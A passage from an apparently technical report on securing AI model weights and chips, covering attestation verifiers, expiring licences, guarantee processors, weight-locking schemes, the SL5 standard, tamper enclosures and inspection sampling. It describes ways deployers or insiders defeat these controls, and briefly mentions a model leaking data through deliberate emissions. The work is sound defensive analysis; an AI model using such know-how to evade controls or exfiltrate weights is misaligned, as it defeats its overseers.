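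CENSUS connected the processor's attestation to the GPU's evidence by hand, because Intel's combined check did not work on Google's cloud at the time. It put a hash of the server's certificate into the processor's attestation, then requested the GPU's evidence over a connection that used the same certificate. This let the client tell that the measured virtual machine had passed on the GPU's evidence. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, includes the GPU's evidence in the server's combined report and checks it alongside the processor's measurement. According to Intel, its joint service with NVIDIA saves customers from consulting two services. But a service that checks both chips still has to establish that they work together.

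The virtual machine must also send the weights only through an encrypted channel to the GPU that signed the evidence. The GPU's driver sets up this channel, and CENSUS notes that the GPU's attestation does not cover the driver. A malicious driver could tamper with the set-up, so the processor's measurement has to include the driver.

These methods all rely on the processor's statement, so they would not have stopped TEE.fail. Someone with the processor's attestation key can sign a statement that includes any GPU's evidence. Having the GPU also sign the public key of the virtual machine it is connected to would help, but the GPU would have to check the processor's evidence to know that the machine was protected. For 1,000 known servers, the developer could record at installation which GPUs belong to which processor. This would stop the deployer from borrowing a GPU from elsewhere, but not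 from misusing the listed one.

### Who checks the verifier

An independent organisation could run the verifier if the developer and the deployer distrust each other. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, argues that hardware attestation shifts the need for trust without removing it, since someone still has to trust the chip maker's statements and the verifier's independence. Independence from the chip maker matters too. A developer that uses Intel's service to check Intel's chips depends on Intel for the certificates, the patch status and the verdict. CENSUS also tested a method in which the client downloads Intel's data and makes every check itself. This takes more work, but the client no longer has to trust the service.

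TrustMee addresses tampering with the code that checks attestation evidence. Each attestation identifies a small program, called a verification component, that can check it. The verifier computes the component's hash and runs it in a sandbox, where it cannot reach the verifier's signing key or interfere with other checks. The signed result includes the hash, and the policy lists which components it accepts. If a deployer submits a component that approves everything, the policy rejects it because it is not on the list. TrustMee added less than 3 milliseconds for AMD attestations when the host accelerated the cryptography.

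A policy can name one exact component, which prevents a return to an older version with a known flaw. Alternatively, it can accept anything signed by a chosen supplier, which makes updates easier but lets the supplier choose the version. TrustMee still relies on an uncompromised host, a sound sandbox and an honest chip maker. It cannot detect a mistake in an approved component, though the damage is limited to the type of hardware that component checks.

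The developer could also require several verifiers to agree. If the key service just counts their approvals, an attacker can tamper with the count, so it is safer to split the decryption key. Suppose the key is the digit 7. One service holds a random digit, 4, and another holds 3, and the loader adds them and keeps the last digit of the sum. Either digit alone reveals nothing about the key. Each service makes its own check before it sends its share, so an attacker has to deceive or take over both. However, no server can start while either service is down.

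The gain from using two verifiers depends on how different they are. If each has, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.04 percent. If half of each verifier's risk comes from a shared library, the chance is about 1 percent. Trustee and Veraison, another open-source verifier, each maintain their own code for the same chips, which Sadri Sinaki and colleagues regard as duplicated effort. This duplication is useful to a developer that wants two independent checks, and running the same TrustMee component on both verifiers would give up much of the benefit.

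A verifier can run inside a TEE and attest its own code before it receives its signing key. This reveals altered code, but false reference values go undetected unless the measurement covers them too. Someone must also check the verifier's attestation against its own reference value. To avoid an endless chain of verifiers, the developer can have several people build the verifier separately and compare the hashes. The TEE must also be sound, so it makes sense to use a processor from a different maker than those in the deployer's servers. The deployer at least cannot easily attach an interposer to a machine in the developer's building.

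Public logs make false reference values easier to detect. The developer publishes every value in a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly rewrite, and the verifier accepts only values from the list. With a hash tree like the one for memory, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a value is among a million entries. An attacker can still add a rogue value but must do so publicly. If the developer compares the log with its own releases every hour, it will notice the rogue value within an hour, but a server may already have the decryption key by then. Making new values wait a day before they take effect would close this gap, but it would also delay security updates. The log's operator must also show everyone the same list.

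## Tampering with checks that run on the deployer's own hardware

A developer can use a remote verifier, out of the deployer's hands, only if the servers can connect to it. Some data centres have no outside network connection, for security reasons, and the owner of a smuggled chip will keep it offline. In these cases the verifier has to be inside a chip that the deployer holds. The deployer can then restart the check as often as it likes, cut the power halfway through, and replace any data that the chip stores outside itself.

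Most proposals for such chips use a licence that expires. O'Gara and colleagues compare it to a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows down until its owner gets a new licence.

### What a licence check relies on

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a basic licensing scheme that a chip maker could perhaps add to existing AI chips through a firmware update. A regulator signs a licence, a small file that names one chip, has a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example permits 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week's work at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip checks the signature, the name and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and counts them down as it works. At zero it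 stops and looks for the next licence. In the running example, the developer could issue such licences for the deployer's 1,000 servers.

None of this works without secure boot, the signature check on firmware at start-up. If it is missing, the deployer can load firmware that has no licence check at all. (A well-timed voltage glitch can have the same effect.)

Secure boot accepts old firmware, because the maker's signature on a version from before licensing began remains valid. A chip with rollback protection stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and rejects anything older. The maker has to raise this number after every security fix, and the deployer has to install the update. Otherwise the deployer can keep using a flawed release indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence should also specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip without the update stops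 working when its current licence ends. With three-month licences, the deployer could still run the flawed version for up to three months.

The chip also needs an identity that nobody can change, or its owner could use one licence on thousands of chips.

It is harder for the chip to track which licences it has used. Suppose it writes "last licence used: 41" to an ordinary memory chip on the circuit board. The deployer copies this record, uses licence 42, and then restores the copy. The chip reads 41 and accepts licence 42 again. Signing the record does not help, because the old record also has a valid signature. This is the same freshness problem that arises with a server's main memory, but with only a few bytes of stored data.

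One solution is to burn a fuse inside the chip for every licence, because nobody can unburn it. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection, but the brief doesn't show how many fuses are free. Petrie guesses that chips in general have tens or hundreds free. With 100 fuses and a service life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because in Petrie's design the unused part of a licence disappears when the power goes off. A server that restarted every week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years.

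Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number at start-up and accept only a licence that contains it, so there is no record to restore. But the site has to send the number out and receive the licence back, so it is not completely cut off. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences to isolated sites through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. That would work for numbered licences but not for this kind.

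A licence that expires on a certain date needs a clock that the deployer can't stop or set back. The deployer can change the server's own clock, and a clock inside the chip needs power even when the server is off. A licence that expires after a set number of chip cycles doesn't need a clock, but the deployer can leave chips idle to save up their allowance, or hoard unused licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that before issuing more licences, the regulator ask for a statement signed by the chip that it has used its earlier ones.

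The deployer may also tamper with the wires that carry the count. Requiring several counters to agree makes this harder, provided that a disagreement leads to a penalty. Petrie suggests that the chip should discard the rest of its allowance if the counters disagree, since otherwise the deployer could try again.

All these protections fail if the regulator's signing key leaks, because whoever has it can issue licences for every chip. Petrie proposes requiring several regulators to sign, for instance two thirds of an approved group. The key that signs the firmware is just as sensitive. A dishonest employee of the chip maker could slip a backdoor into an official release without stealing that key.

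### Checks the deployer can skip

A licence check produces a yes or no answer, and another part of the chip acts on it. A deployer that can change the answer or disable the part that acts on it doesn't need to forge a licence. Petrie lists both possibilities for the firmware design: the deployer may find a way to use the chip without triggering the comparison with the allowance, or may disable the mechanism that halts the chip.

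Decryption is different because the program needs its result. Take three weights, 2, 5 and 8, and encrypt them by adding the key 6 and keeping the last digit, which gives 8, 1 and 4. A deployer that skips the decryption step can still run the program, but it will calculate with 8, 1 and 4 and produce nonsense. (Real encryption is of course much stronger, but the consequence of skipping it is the same.)

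The strength of this protection depends on how the key is obtained. If the chip stores the key and releases it after comparing two measurements, the deployer can attack that comparison instead. It is safer to derive the key from the measurement itself, as DICE does with signing keys. Petrie and Aarne apply the same idea to a sealed enclosure, where the chip would derive its key from physical variations in the walls.

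Time limits are difficult to enforce by encrypting the weights. A date is not a secret, and a chip that could calculate the key yesterday can usually do so again today, unless it has since erased something it needs. An offline licence with an expiry date will therefore probably still depend on a yes-or-no check, even if the weights are encrypted.

Even a decryption key that nobody can bypass protects the weights only until the first lawful unlock, which leaves them unencrypted in the memory of the deployer's machine. Petrie and Aarne see the same weakness in a proposal to encrypt the firmware that an accelerator needs in order to run. An attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could unlock all of their devices, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

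A licence on computation can tolerate more tampering than a safeguard against data theft can. Petrie and Aarne note that evading licences might require modifying thousands or millions of accelerators, whereas stealing data might require compromising only one. An attack that takes a skilled technician a week per chip would hardly matter to an export-control agency worried about a cluster of 50,000 chips, but it would be enough for the developer in the running example to lose the model.

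### Three designs for the local check

The cheapest design reuses counters already in the chip. According to a RAND report that Ansari summarises, the H100 counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over its links, and tracks its power consumption. A licence could cap some of these. RAND describes a scheme in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1 percent of its normal performance, and compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee. Petrie has a similar firmware design that counts clock cycles, and estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

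Ansari ranks reused counters as the weakest of the three designs against an adversary, because they are meant for debugging and can be reached through firmware interfaces. In *FACEB13D exploit*, a 2026 talk at the MRMCD conference, Petri Krohn reported unlocking 64 gigabytes of memory and the full computing speed of a restricted NVIDIA cryptocurrency-mining card, which shows that an owner can undo limits set in firmware.

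Petrie and Aarne's design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), adds a separate "guarantee processor" in a protective enclosure to monitor the accelerator and check that its work follows agreed rules. In the version they favour, all data and instructions reach the accelerator through an "interlock", which is the guarantee processor's part of the circuit. A deployer that disconnected the interlock would also cut the accelerator off from its data.

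An interlock could also encrypt the data leaving the enclosure so that someone who taps the wires can't read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take about 0.5 percent of an H100's computing power for traffic to the rest of the server, 3 percent for the fast links between GPUs, and 11 percent for traffic to the GPU's own memory. Dedicated circuits might reduce these figures. Ansari points out that nobody has yet published how much passing everything through one processor reduces performance.

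The guarantee processor can enforce rules that a simple licence can't, such as a limit on the total computation behind a model. To do this, it must avoid counting the same operations twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each keeps only a running total, the first adds the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and records 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. Each processor therefore keeps a separate count for every accelerator that contributed. For a cluster of a million accelerators, the list takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already exchange.

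A deployer could try to get around the limit by stopping a training run just below it and feeding the partly trained model into a "new" run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would require either that an auditor vouch for outside data or that the deployer wait before using it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a wait of three months, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need ten restarts and at least 30 months.

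Petrie and Aarne's attack analysis also covers firmware bugs, badly specified rules, physical changes such as resetting the operation counter, hidden connections between clusters that are supposed to be separate, and theft of the keys that authorise the devices. Firmware bugs and badly specified rules seem the most dangerous of these, because an attacker who finds one can exploit it on a whole fleet of chips. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state that openly broke a treaty might assign thousands of experts to look for such flaws. A participating state could also plant a weakness while helping to design the hardware. To guard against backdoors, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which run the same instructions and decide by majority vote.

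*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single processor with thousands of small security blocks. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right, until its allowance runs out. The chip has to stop by itself because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location.

Each block generates a 128-bit random number and accepts only a licence that contains this number and is signed by the authority, whose public key is part of the circuit. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so the deployer has no old state to restore. The deployer can reuse an old licence only if a new number matches an old one. If the numbers are truly random, the chance of this is about 10⁻²⁵ for each new number, even after 36 trillion licences.

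Petrie's design is meant to withstand a secret project with a $1 billion budget trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips, or up to $100,000 per chip. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits next to them. If an attacker had to disable 5,000 blocks, and each attempt had a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip intact, fewer than 1 chip in 100 would survive. Petrie adds that the newest chips have features smaller than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve.

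This calculation assumes that the deployer has to attack the blocks one by one. A flaw in the shared design or theft of the authority's signing key would affect all of them at once. The deployer might also find a way to compute that avoids the blocks, so Petrie wants auditors to check that several blocks control every path through the chip. To limit the damage from a design flaw, Petrie proposes mixing different kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

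The blocks without cryptography each hold 10,000 secret bits, and the authority keeps a copy. For every licence, a block requests 50 bits chosen at random. After 100 licences the deployer has seen up to half of the secret, so it has to guess about 25 bits each time. Petrie estimates that this takes 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second. The estimate looks too optimistic if the deployer can get a new request after every wrong guess, because some requests will be mostly for bits it already knows. If it knows half of the bits and guesses half of the rest correctly, it gets each requested bit right three quarters of the time. The chance of getting all 50 right is then (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million, so the attack takes about three weeks at one attempt per second.

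| Design | What the deployer has to defeat | Main weakness | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused counters | The firmware that reads and enforces them | Accessible through firmware interfaces | Within about a year, by Petrie's 2024 estimate |
| Guarantee processor | One processor and its enclosure | One flaw opens the whole device | Two to four years if it fits existing hardware easily |
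| Embedded security blocks | Most of several thousand blocks | A shared flaw affects every block; no common enclosure | A future generation of chips |

Ansari recommends reused counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. Ansari acknowledges that the scattered blocks provide redundancy but considers a single enclosed processor easier to protect.

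The ranking of the counters seems right, but the choice between embedded blocks and a guarantee processor depends on what the chip has to prevent. Embedded blocks suit a government that wants to make smuggled chips useless, since a smuggler needs many chips and would have to defeat the blocks on each one. They do little for a developer that wants to keep its weights secret, because the deployer can copy the weights from a licensed chip and run them on hardware without the blocks. A guarantee processor could help with secrecy because it can encrypt what leaves the enclosure, at least until the deployer manages to open an enclosure.

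### Locks built into the weights

A developer can also alter the model so that even an unencrypted copy works badly without a particular chip or key. This is meant to preserve some protection after the hardware has failed to keep the file secret.

An early scheme of this kind, HPNN (hardware-protected neural network), dates from 2020. A neuron in a typical network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. HPNN gives selected neurons a key bit that can reverse the sign of the sum. If the correct sum is 3, a wrong key bit turns it into −3, so the neuron outputs zero. The developer trains the model with the secret key in place, and only approved chips contain the key.

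Researchers later found the key without opening the chip. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) explains that they recovered key information from the locked model's structure and weights, combined with queries to a working copy that returned its output scores. The paper distinguishes an attacker who copies the locked file from one who recovers usable weights and one who keeps using the approved device. A lock may stop the first and still fail against the other two.

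HPNN also has little effect on large language models, which tolerate changes to many of their neurons. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, found that a wrong HPNN key made most of their test models only slightly worse. Their own scheme targets a few neurons with unusually large influence. It shuffles the values in one layer in groups of 16, each with about 20 trillion possible orders, and a small circuit in the accelerator puts them back in order if it has the right key. Before shuffling, the scheme blends the influential values with their neighbours, so that an attacker can't restore most of the model's ability by correctly placing just a few of them.

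With a 7,168-bit key, the lock adds less than 0.1 percent to the computation, and a wrong key made all four test models unusable. In their strongest attack, Li and colleagues restored at most 86 percent of the shuffled neurons to their original positions when there were 256, and at most 38 percent when there were 8,192. When they replaced the shuffling with HPNN's sign reversal, the attack recovered the entire key for one of the models.

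These attacks ran for no more than two hours each on a single workstation GPU, so they are weak evidence of what a deployer with 1,000 servers and several months could do. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot read the key from the accelerator or run other models on it. A deployer that could send numbers of its choice through the circuit would learn the key from the order in which they came out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because the whole lock sits in one block of the model, an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for that block using the answers of a working device.

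Earlier locks tend to fail when someone trains the model further. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, November 2025) addresses this problem with AdaLoc, which removes about 5 percent of the weights, chosen from the most influential neurons, and uses them as the key. All later updates change only these weights, so the developer can send authorised users a new key instead of a whole new model, and the old copy remains useless without the key.

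Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. After an update, the model classified 88.88 percent of images correctly with the key and 1.02 percent without it, about the rate of random guessing. Under the same conditions, models locked with three earlier schemes still reached 76 to 87 percent without a key. Wang and colleagues then let an attacker retrain the locked model on a fifth of the original data. The retrained model reached 6.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and at most 28.3 percent on two easier sets with ten categories each.

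All these models classify images or text. Wang and colleagues did not test generative models, which they expect may spread their abilities over more of their weights. The key would also be very large, since 5 percent of a model with 400 billion weights is 20 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at two bytes each. A large server could hold this in protected memory, but the developer would in effect have to keep a second file of weights secret.

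How much these locks help depends on how the hardware fails. If the key that encrypts the stored file leaks, AdaLoc would still protect the model, provided that the missing weights were sent separately under another key. But if the deployer can read a running server's memory, for example with an interposer like DDRop, it will find the missing weights along with the rest, and AdaLoc adds no protection. Wang and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that break the TEE.

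The shuffling lock protects better against someone who reads memory, because the weights stay locked even while the model runs. The deployer would get a complete file, but it would work properly only on an accelerator with the right key. To run it elsewhere, the deployer would also have to extract that key or train a replacement for the locked block. HPNN in principle requires the same second step, but that step is much easier because attackers have already recovered its key through queries. No lock of this kind prevents the deployer from continuing to use the model on the approved accelerators it already has.

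## Insiders, supply chains and physical defences

Even if a deployer doesn't want to steal the weights, it may employ a technician who does, or buy a server that somebody altered before delivery. In these cases, the deployer's guards, cameras and records work against the attacker, who has to avoid attention and usually gets little time alone with a server. The attacker may also lack some of the access that the published attacks require. TEE.fail, for example, requires both administrator rights on the host and physical access to the memory wires. If the deployer never gives both to the same person, a dishonest technician has to recruit an administrator or steal a password.

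### Minutes, days or permanent possession

A technician who replaces faulty memory modules can spend several minutes with an open server without arousing suspicion. That is long enough to install an interposer like DDRop, which an accomplice who controls the host can then use remotely until someone finds it. TEE.fail needs about 15 minutes to extract a key, after which the attacker can remove the equipment, leaving nothing to find.

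*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* nevertheless classes these attacks as "loud", because an attacker has to obtain the equipment, get it past the guards, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, and other people may notice at each step. The label is reasonable for Google, whose data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. A deployer with 1,000 servers in a rented hall may have far less protection.

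An administrator may be able to attack a server without physical access. BadAML, an attack published in 2025, exploits the tables that the host uses to describe hardware to a virtual machine. These tables can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to all its memory, including the encrypted part. Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on a server with SEV-SNP. The remedy is to measure the tables as well and have the verifier check the result. Intel's start-up firmware for TDX measures them when configured correctly, but Google's cloud published no signed reference values for them, according to the same review.

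An attacker who has a server for a few days, perhaps while it is away for repair, can use laboratory instruments and restart the machine as often as necessary. The voltage attack on AMD's consumer processors took two to three hours per machine, so a weekend would be more than enough for a similar attack. The attacker still has to return the server in working order, with any seals looking intact.

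An attacker who keeps the chip permanently does not need it to survive, because they only want the key. They can cut the chip open, alter its circuits with a focused ion beam, or read its internal wires with fine probes or a laser while it uses a key. The developer can limit the damage by deleting a server from the approved list on the day it is stolen or leaves the building for repair or disposal, so that a key extracted after that date unlocks nothing new.

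### Access before delivery and by legal order

*ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, notes that packaging, testing and similar steps may give as many as ten parties access to a chip before the deployer receives it. The worst case is a change to the circuit during manufacture, which could bypass every other protection. An easier attack is to fit an interposer to the finished server, which a warehouse worker or a customs service could do. Attestation would not reveal the interposer, but the attacker would still need a way to control the host once the server was running.

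A state can also gain access by ordering companies to cooperate. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone about the demand. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that such a letter could force a cloud company to monitor the data going in and out of a TEE, and a chip maker to hand over device keys. According to the paper, a government would need both companies' cooperation to defeat the TEE completely.

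The legal part of this argument looks overstated, since a demand for records is an odd way to make a company install monitoring equipment, though other laws may give governments that power. The argument also seems too optimistic about the TEE, because an operator under orders could use an interposer to extract the key from its own server without the chip maker's help.

Spreading the servers over several countries does not keep the weights secret. If three operators in three countries run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a wrong answer. But each operator holds the weights, and any one of them could leak them if ordered to.

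### The SL5 standard

RAND's highest security level for model weights, SL5, is for developers who expect such attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a list of requirements. Version 0.1, a draft from March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that AI developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

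The assumed adversary is equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of published research. It has the infrastructure of a state and can work on one operation for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Since it needs only one readable copy of the weights, it could in principle spend the entire budget on attacking a single server.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard for a developer's own facilities, which must not connect to outside networks. In the running example, the deployer's building would have to join the developer's closed network through encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers. A deployer that serves the public over the internet could not comply, though it could adopt many of the individual measures.

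Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter the server rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone at that level must continuously escort everyone else, including a supplier's technician. Two people must also approve operations on the weights or their keys, which the developer can enforce by splitting a key between them.

The US government guidance on which the standard builds suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Suppose a deployer has 40 cleared people, an attacker has recruited two of them, and a computer picks a random pair each day. There are 780 possible pairs, so the two accomplices have about a 0.13 percent chance of working together on any given day and a 37 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. Random pairing therefore does little more than delay a patient attacker, unless the deployer also watches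 what the pair does.

The alarm rules require guards to respond within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is in approved locked containers. An intruder might fit an interposer in that time. The rules are less useful against insiders, because an authorised technician would not set off the alarm.

The proposed vetting is graded. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two levels add interviews with the person and their references. Screening recurs every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company's checks may be too weak for the adversary they assume, and that developers may need government help. They also leave open whether privacy law in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring they want.

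**Shielded racks.** Servers that process the protected models must stand in metal enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. The shielding is meant to stop someone outside from reading electromagnetic leakage, and to stop a model from sending data by deliberately varying its emissions. It does not protect against a probe or an interposer inside the rack. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether 100 decibels is necessary.

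A hardware limit on outgoing data restricts how fast anything can leave the part of the network that holds the weights, so that a theft takes too long even if nobody notices it. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 800 gigabytes, which would take 74 days to copy out at one megabit per second but less than two hours at one gigabit per second. One megabit per second is very roughly enough to send text answers to a few hundred users at once, so a deployer with 1,000 busy servers would probably need a much higher limit. The limit also does not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

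**Supplier controls.** The buyer keeps an inventory of its suppliers, assesses them continuously, passes its security requirements down to subcontractors and buys from more than one source where it can. Before accepting accelerators, it tests a sample to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. It may also X-ray critical components. These tests can reveal a fault shared by a whole batch but can easily miss one altered server.

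Tamper protection has to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust, because the weights are unencrypted wherever the chip calculates with them.

Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators do not yet meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks still depend on the central processor's TEE, and physical attacks remain out of scope. The chips also do not protect against a host that combines permitted operations in a harmful order. For example, a host could extract the weights by combining a signed operation that copies data between two areas of memory with another that sends results to the host.

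Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations without relying on the central processor. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination leaks data. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write. Most of the other missing features have to be designed in before manufacture, so buyers must ask for them years ahead.

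### Seals and enclosures

The draft does not prescribe a form of tamper protection. A tamper-evident seal is the simplest, since it only has to show an inspector that somebody opened the case. Roger Johnston, who led a seal-testing team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, showed that practised people with cheap tools could defeat many commercial seals within minutes. Petrie and Aarne mention that even Cold War seals can apparently be broken. They would combine several kinds of seal with round-the-clock cameras, and expect this to make it hard for an attacker to open a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

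A tamper-responsive enclosure responds to tampering without waiting for an inspection. A fine conducting mesh runs through its walls, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall changes the reading, and the device erases its keys. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltage and rapid temperature changes. A battery keeps the system running when the power is off.

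In the running example, the device must also erase the decrypted weights. Overwriting 80 gigabytes of GPU memory at 3 terabytes per second takes about 27 milliseconds. If the memory is encrypted, erasing its key is faster. The device should also report the event, so that nobody puts a compromised server back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest a regular "all OK" signal whose absence triggers an investigation.

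To enforce a licence, the enclosure would have to destroy the accelerator, for example by discharging a capacitor through it. A false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip. If the enclosure only erases keys, a false alarm interrupts the deployer's work until the developer checks the server and releases the key again.

Some of these enclosures have a good record. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost to the attacker of each additional device is difficult to estimate.

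The third type of enclosure is itself a physical unclonable function and produces the key from its own walls. Suppose the device measures four sections of the mesh and gets 12, 7, 9 and 14. It writes 1 for each reading above 10 and 0 for the others, which gives 1001, and it calculates the key from that pattern. A drill that damages the last section might lower its reading to 3. The pattern becomes 1000, and the device can no longer calculate the right key. (A real enclosure would need far more sections, and error correction, since the 9 might drift to 11 on a warm day.)

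This design needs no battery, because there is no stored key to erase. But generating the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors respond within about a millisecond. An attacker who breaks in while the server is running may therefore reach a key already in use. Petrie and Aarne would add active sensing, or lay out the wires that carry the key so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the wall.

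Heat is a problem for all enclosures around AI chips, since a chip like the NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooler is inside too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and any opening could admit a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path, and using radio signals to check that the foam has kept its shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop could circulate inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

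A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, is easier to cool and quicker to design, but somebody will have to open it for repairs. If a rack holds 72 accelerators and each has, say, a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that none fails is only 2.5 percent. The manufacturer could install spares so that the rack keeps working after several failures. A larger enclosure also means that one successful break-in would expose the whole rack.

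TEE.fail and DDRop both attack the central processor's main memory, so an enclosure around only the accelerator would not stop them. To protect the running example against these attacks, the enclosure also has to contain the processor and its memory modules, which means enclosing at least a whole server tray.

### Inspecting a sample

Opening and examining all 1,000 servers takes a lot of time, so an inspector may check only some of them. Let N be the number of servers, m the number that somebody has tampered with, and k the number inspected, chosen at random. C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k servers out of N, and C(N−m,k) is the number of those choices that avoid every tampered one. The chance that the sample includes at least one tampered server is therefore

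P = 1 − C(N−m,k) / C(N,k)

Suppose one of four servers has been tampered with and inspectors check two at random. Three of the six possible pairs leave out the tampered server, so the chance of checking it is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent.

If the deployer has 1,000 servers and 100 are inspected, the chance of finding at least one tampered server is about 65 percent if ten have been tampered with and 10 percent if only one has. If a smuggler or licence evader had modified 100 servers, the chance would be above 99.99 percent. Inspection is therefore much more effective against attacks that need many machines than against the theft of weights, which needs only one. To reach a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to examine about 260 servers if ten are tampered with and 950 if only one is.

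These figures assume that the inspector recognises tampering whenever they see it. If they overlook half of it, the chance of detection falls from 65 to about 40 percent for ten servers, and from 10 to 5 percent for one. Drawing a fresh random sample of 100 every month raises the chance of inspecting a particular server at least once in a year to 72 percent.

Repeated inspections help only if evidence of the attack remains. DDRop's interposer has to stay in place while the attacker uses it, so an inspector could discover it. A technician who extracts a key with TEE.fail and removes the equipment the same afternoon leaves only signs that the case was opened. Even imperfect seals are useful here, because they preserve evidence of a brief visit until the next inspection.

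### Proof of Cloud and other checks on where a server is

Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues argue in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) that, because physical attacks are out of scope, customers have to trust the place where the server stands. Standard attestation does not identify that place. For example, Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, and anyone with a suitable Intel server can run it in a basement. The resulting attestation looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

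The approved list in the running example excludes such servers if the developer knows which processors are in the deployer's building. Keeping an accurate record of those processors is easy for one deployer with 1,000 servers, but harder for a service that accepts machines from many companies.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, propose to replace private records with Proof of Cloud, a cryptographic proof that a confidential workload runs on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure. One of the two versions they compare is Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which each server generates an identifier at installation and the data-centre company signs a statement that the identifier belongs to its inventory. The server's attestations include the identifier, so a verifier can check that it matches the one in the signed statement. The method is simple, but it doesn't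 cover the hypervisor. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

The second version, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), comes from Flashbots. It compares the start-up measurements in two attestations, one from the processor and one from a TPM that the data-centre company vouches for. On rented servers with untrusted host software, another Intel feature also checks the hypervisor. An attacker could try to combine a processor in one place with a TPM in another, so the verifier challenges both at once and rejects slow replies.

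Several blockchain networks have formed an alliance that is also called Proof of Cloud. For now, it relies on people visiting sites to confirm that each processor is there. The alliance also plans cryptographic and continuous checks, but these were not yet in operation at the time of the same review. Secret Network, one of the networks that WireTap affected, adopted a quicker compromise. Machines in Microsoft's cloud can join with Microsoft's signature, while others must be on a list or approved by a vote.

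A timed location check needs no statement from the data-centre company. A computer at a known location, called the landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 3-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check can help show that a chip has not left a country, but it is much too coarse to identify a building and cannot reveal a technician with an interposer.

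| Check | What the developer has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-processor list | The record of which processors are where | Someone extracts a key from a listed server |
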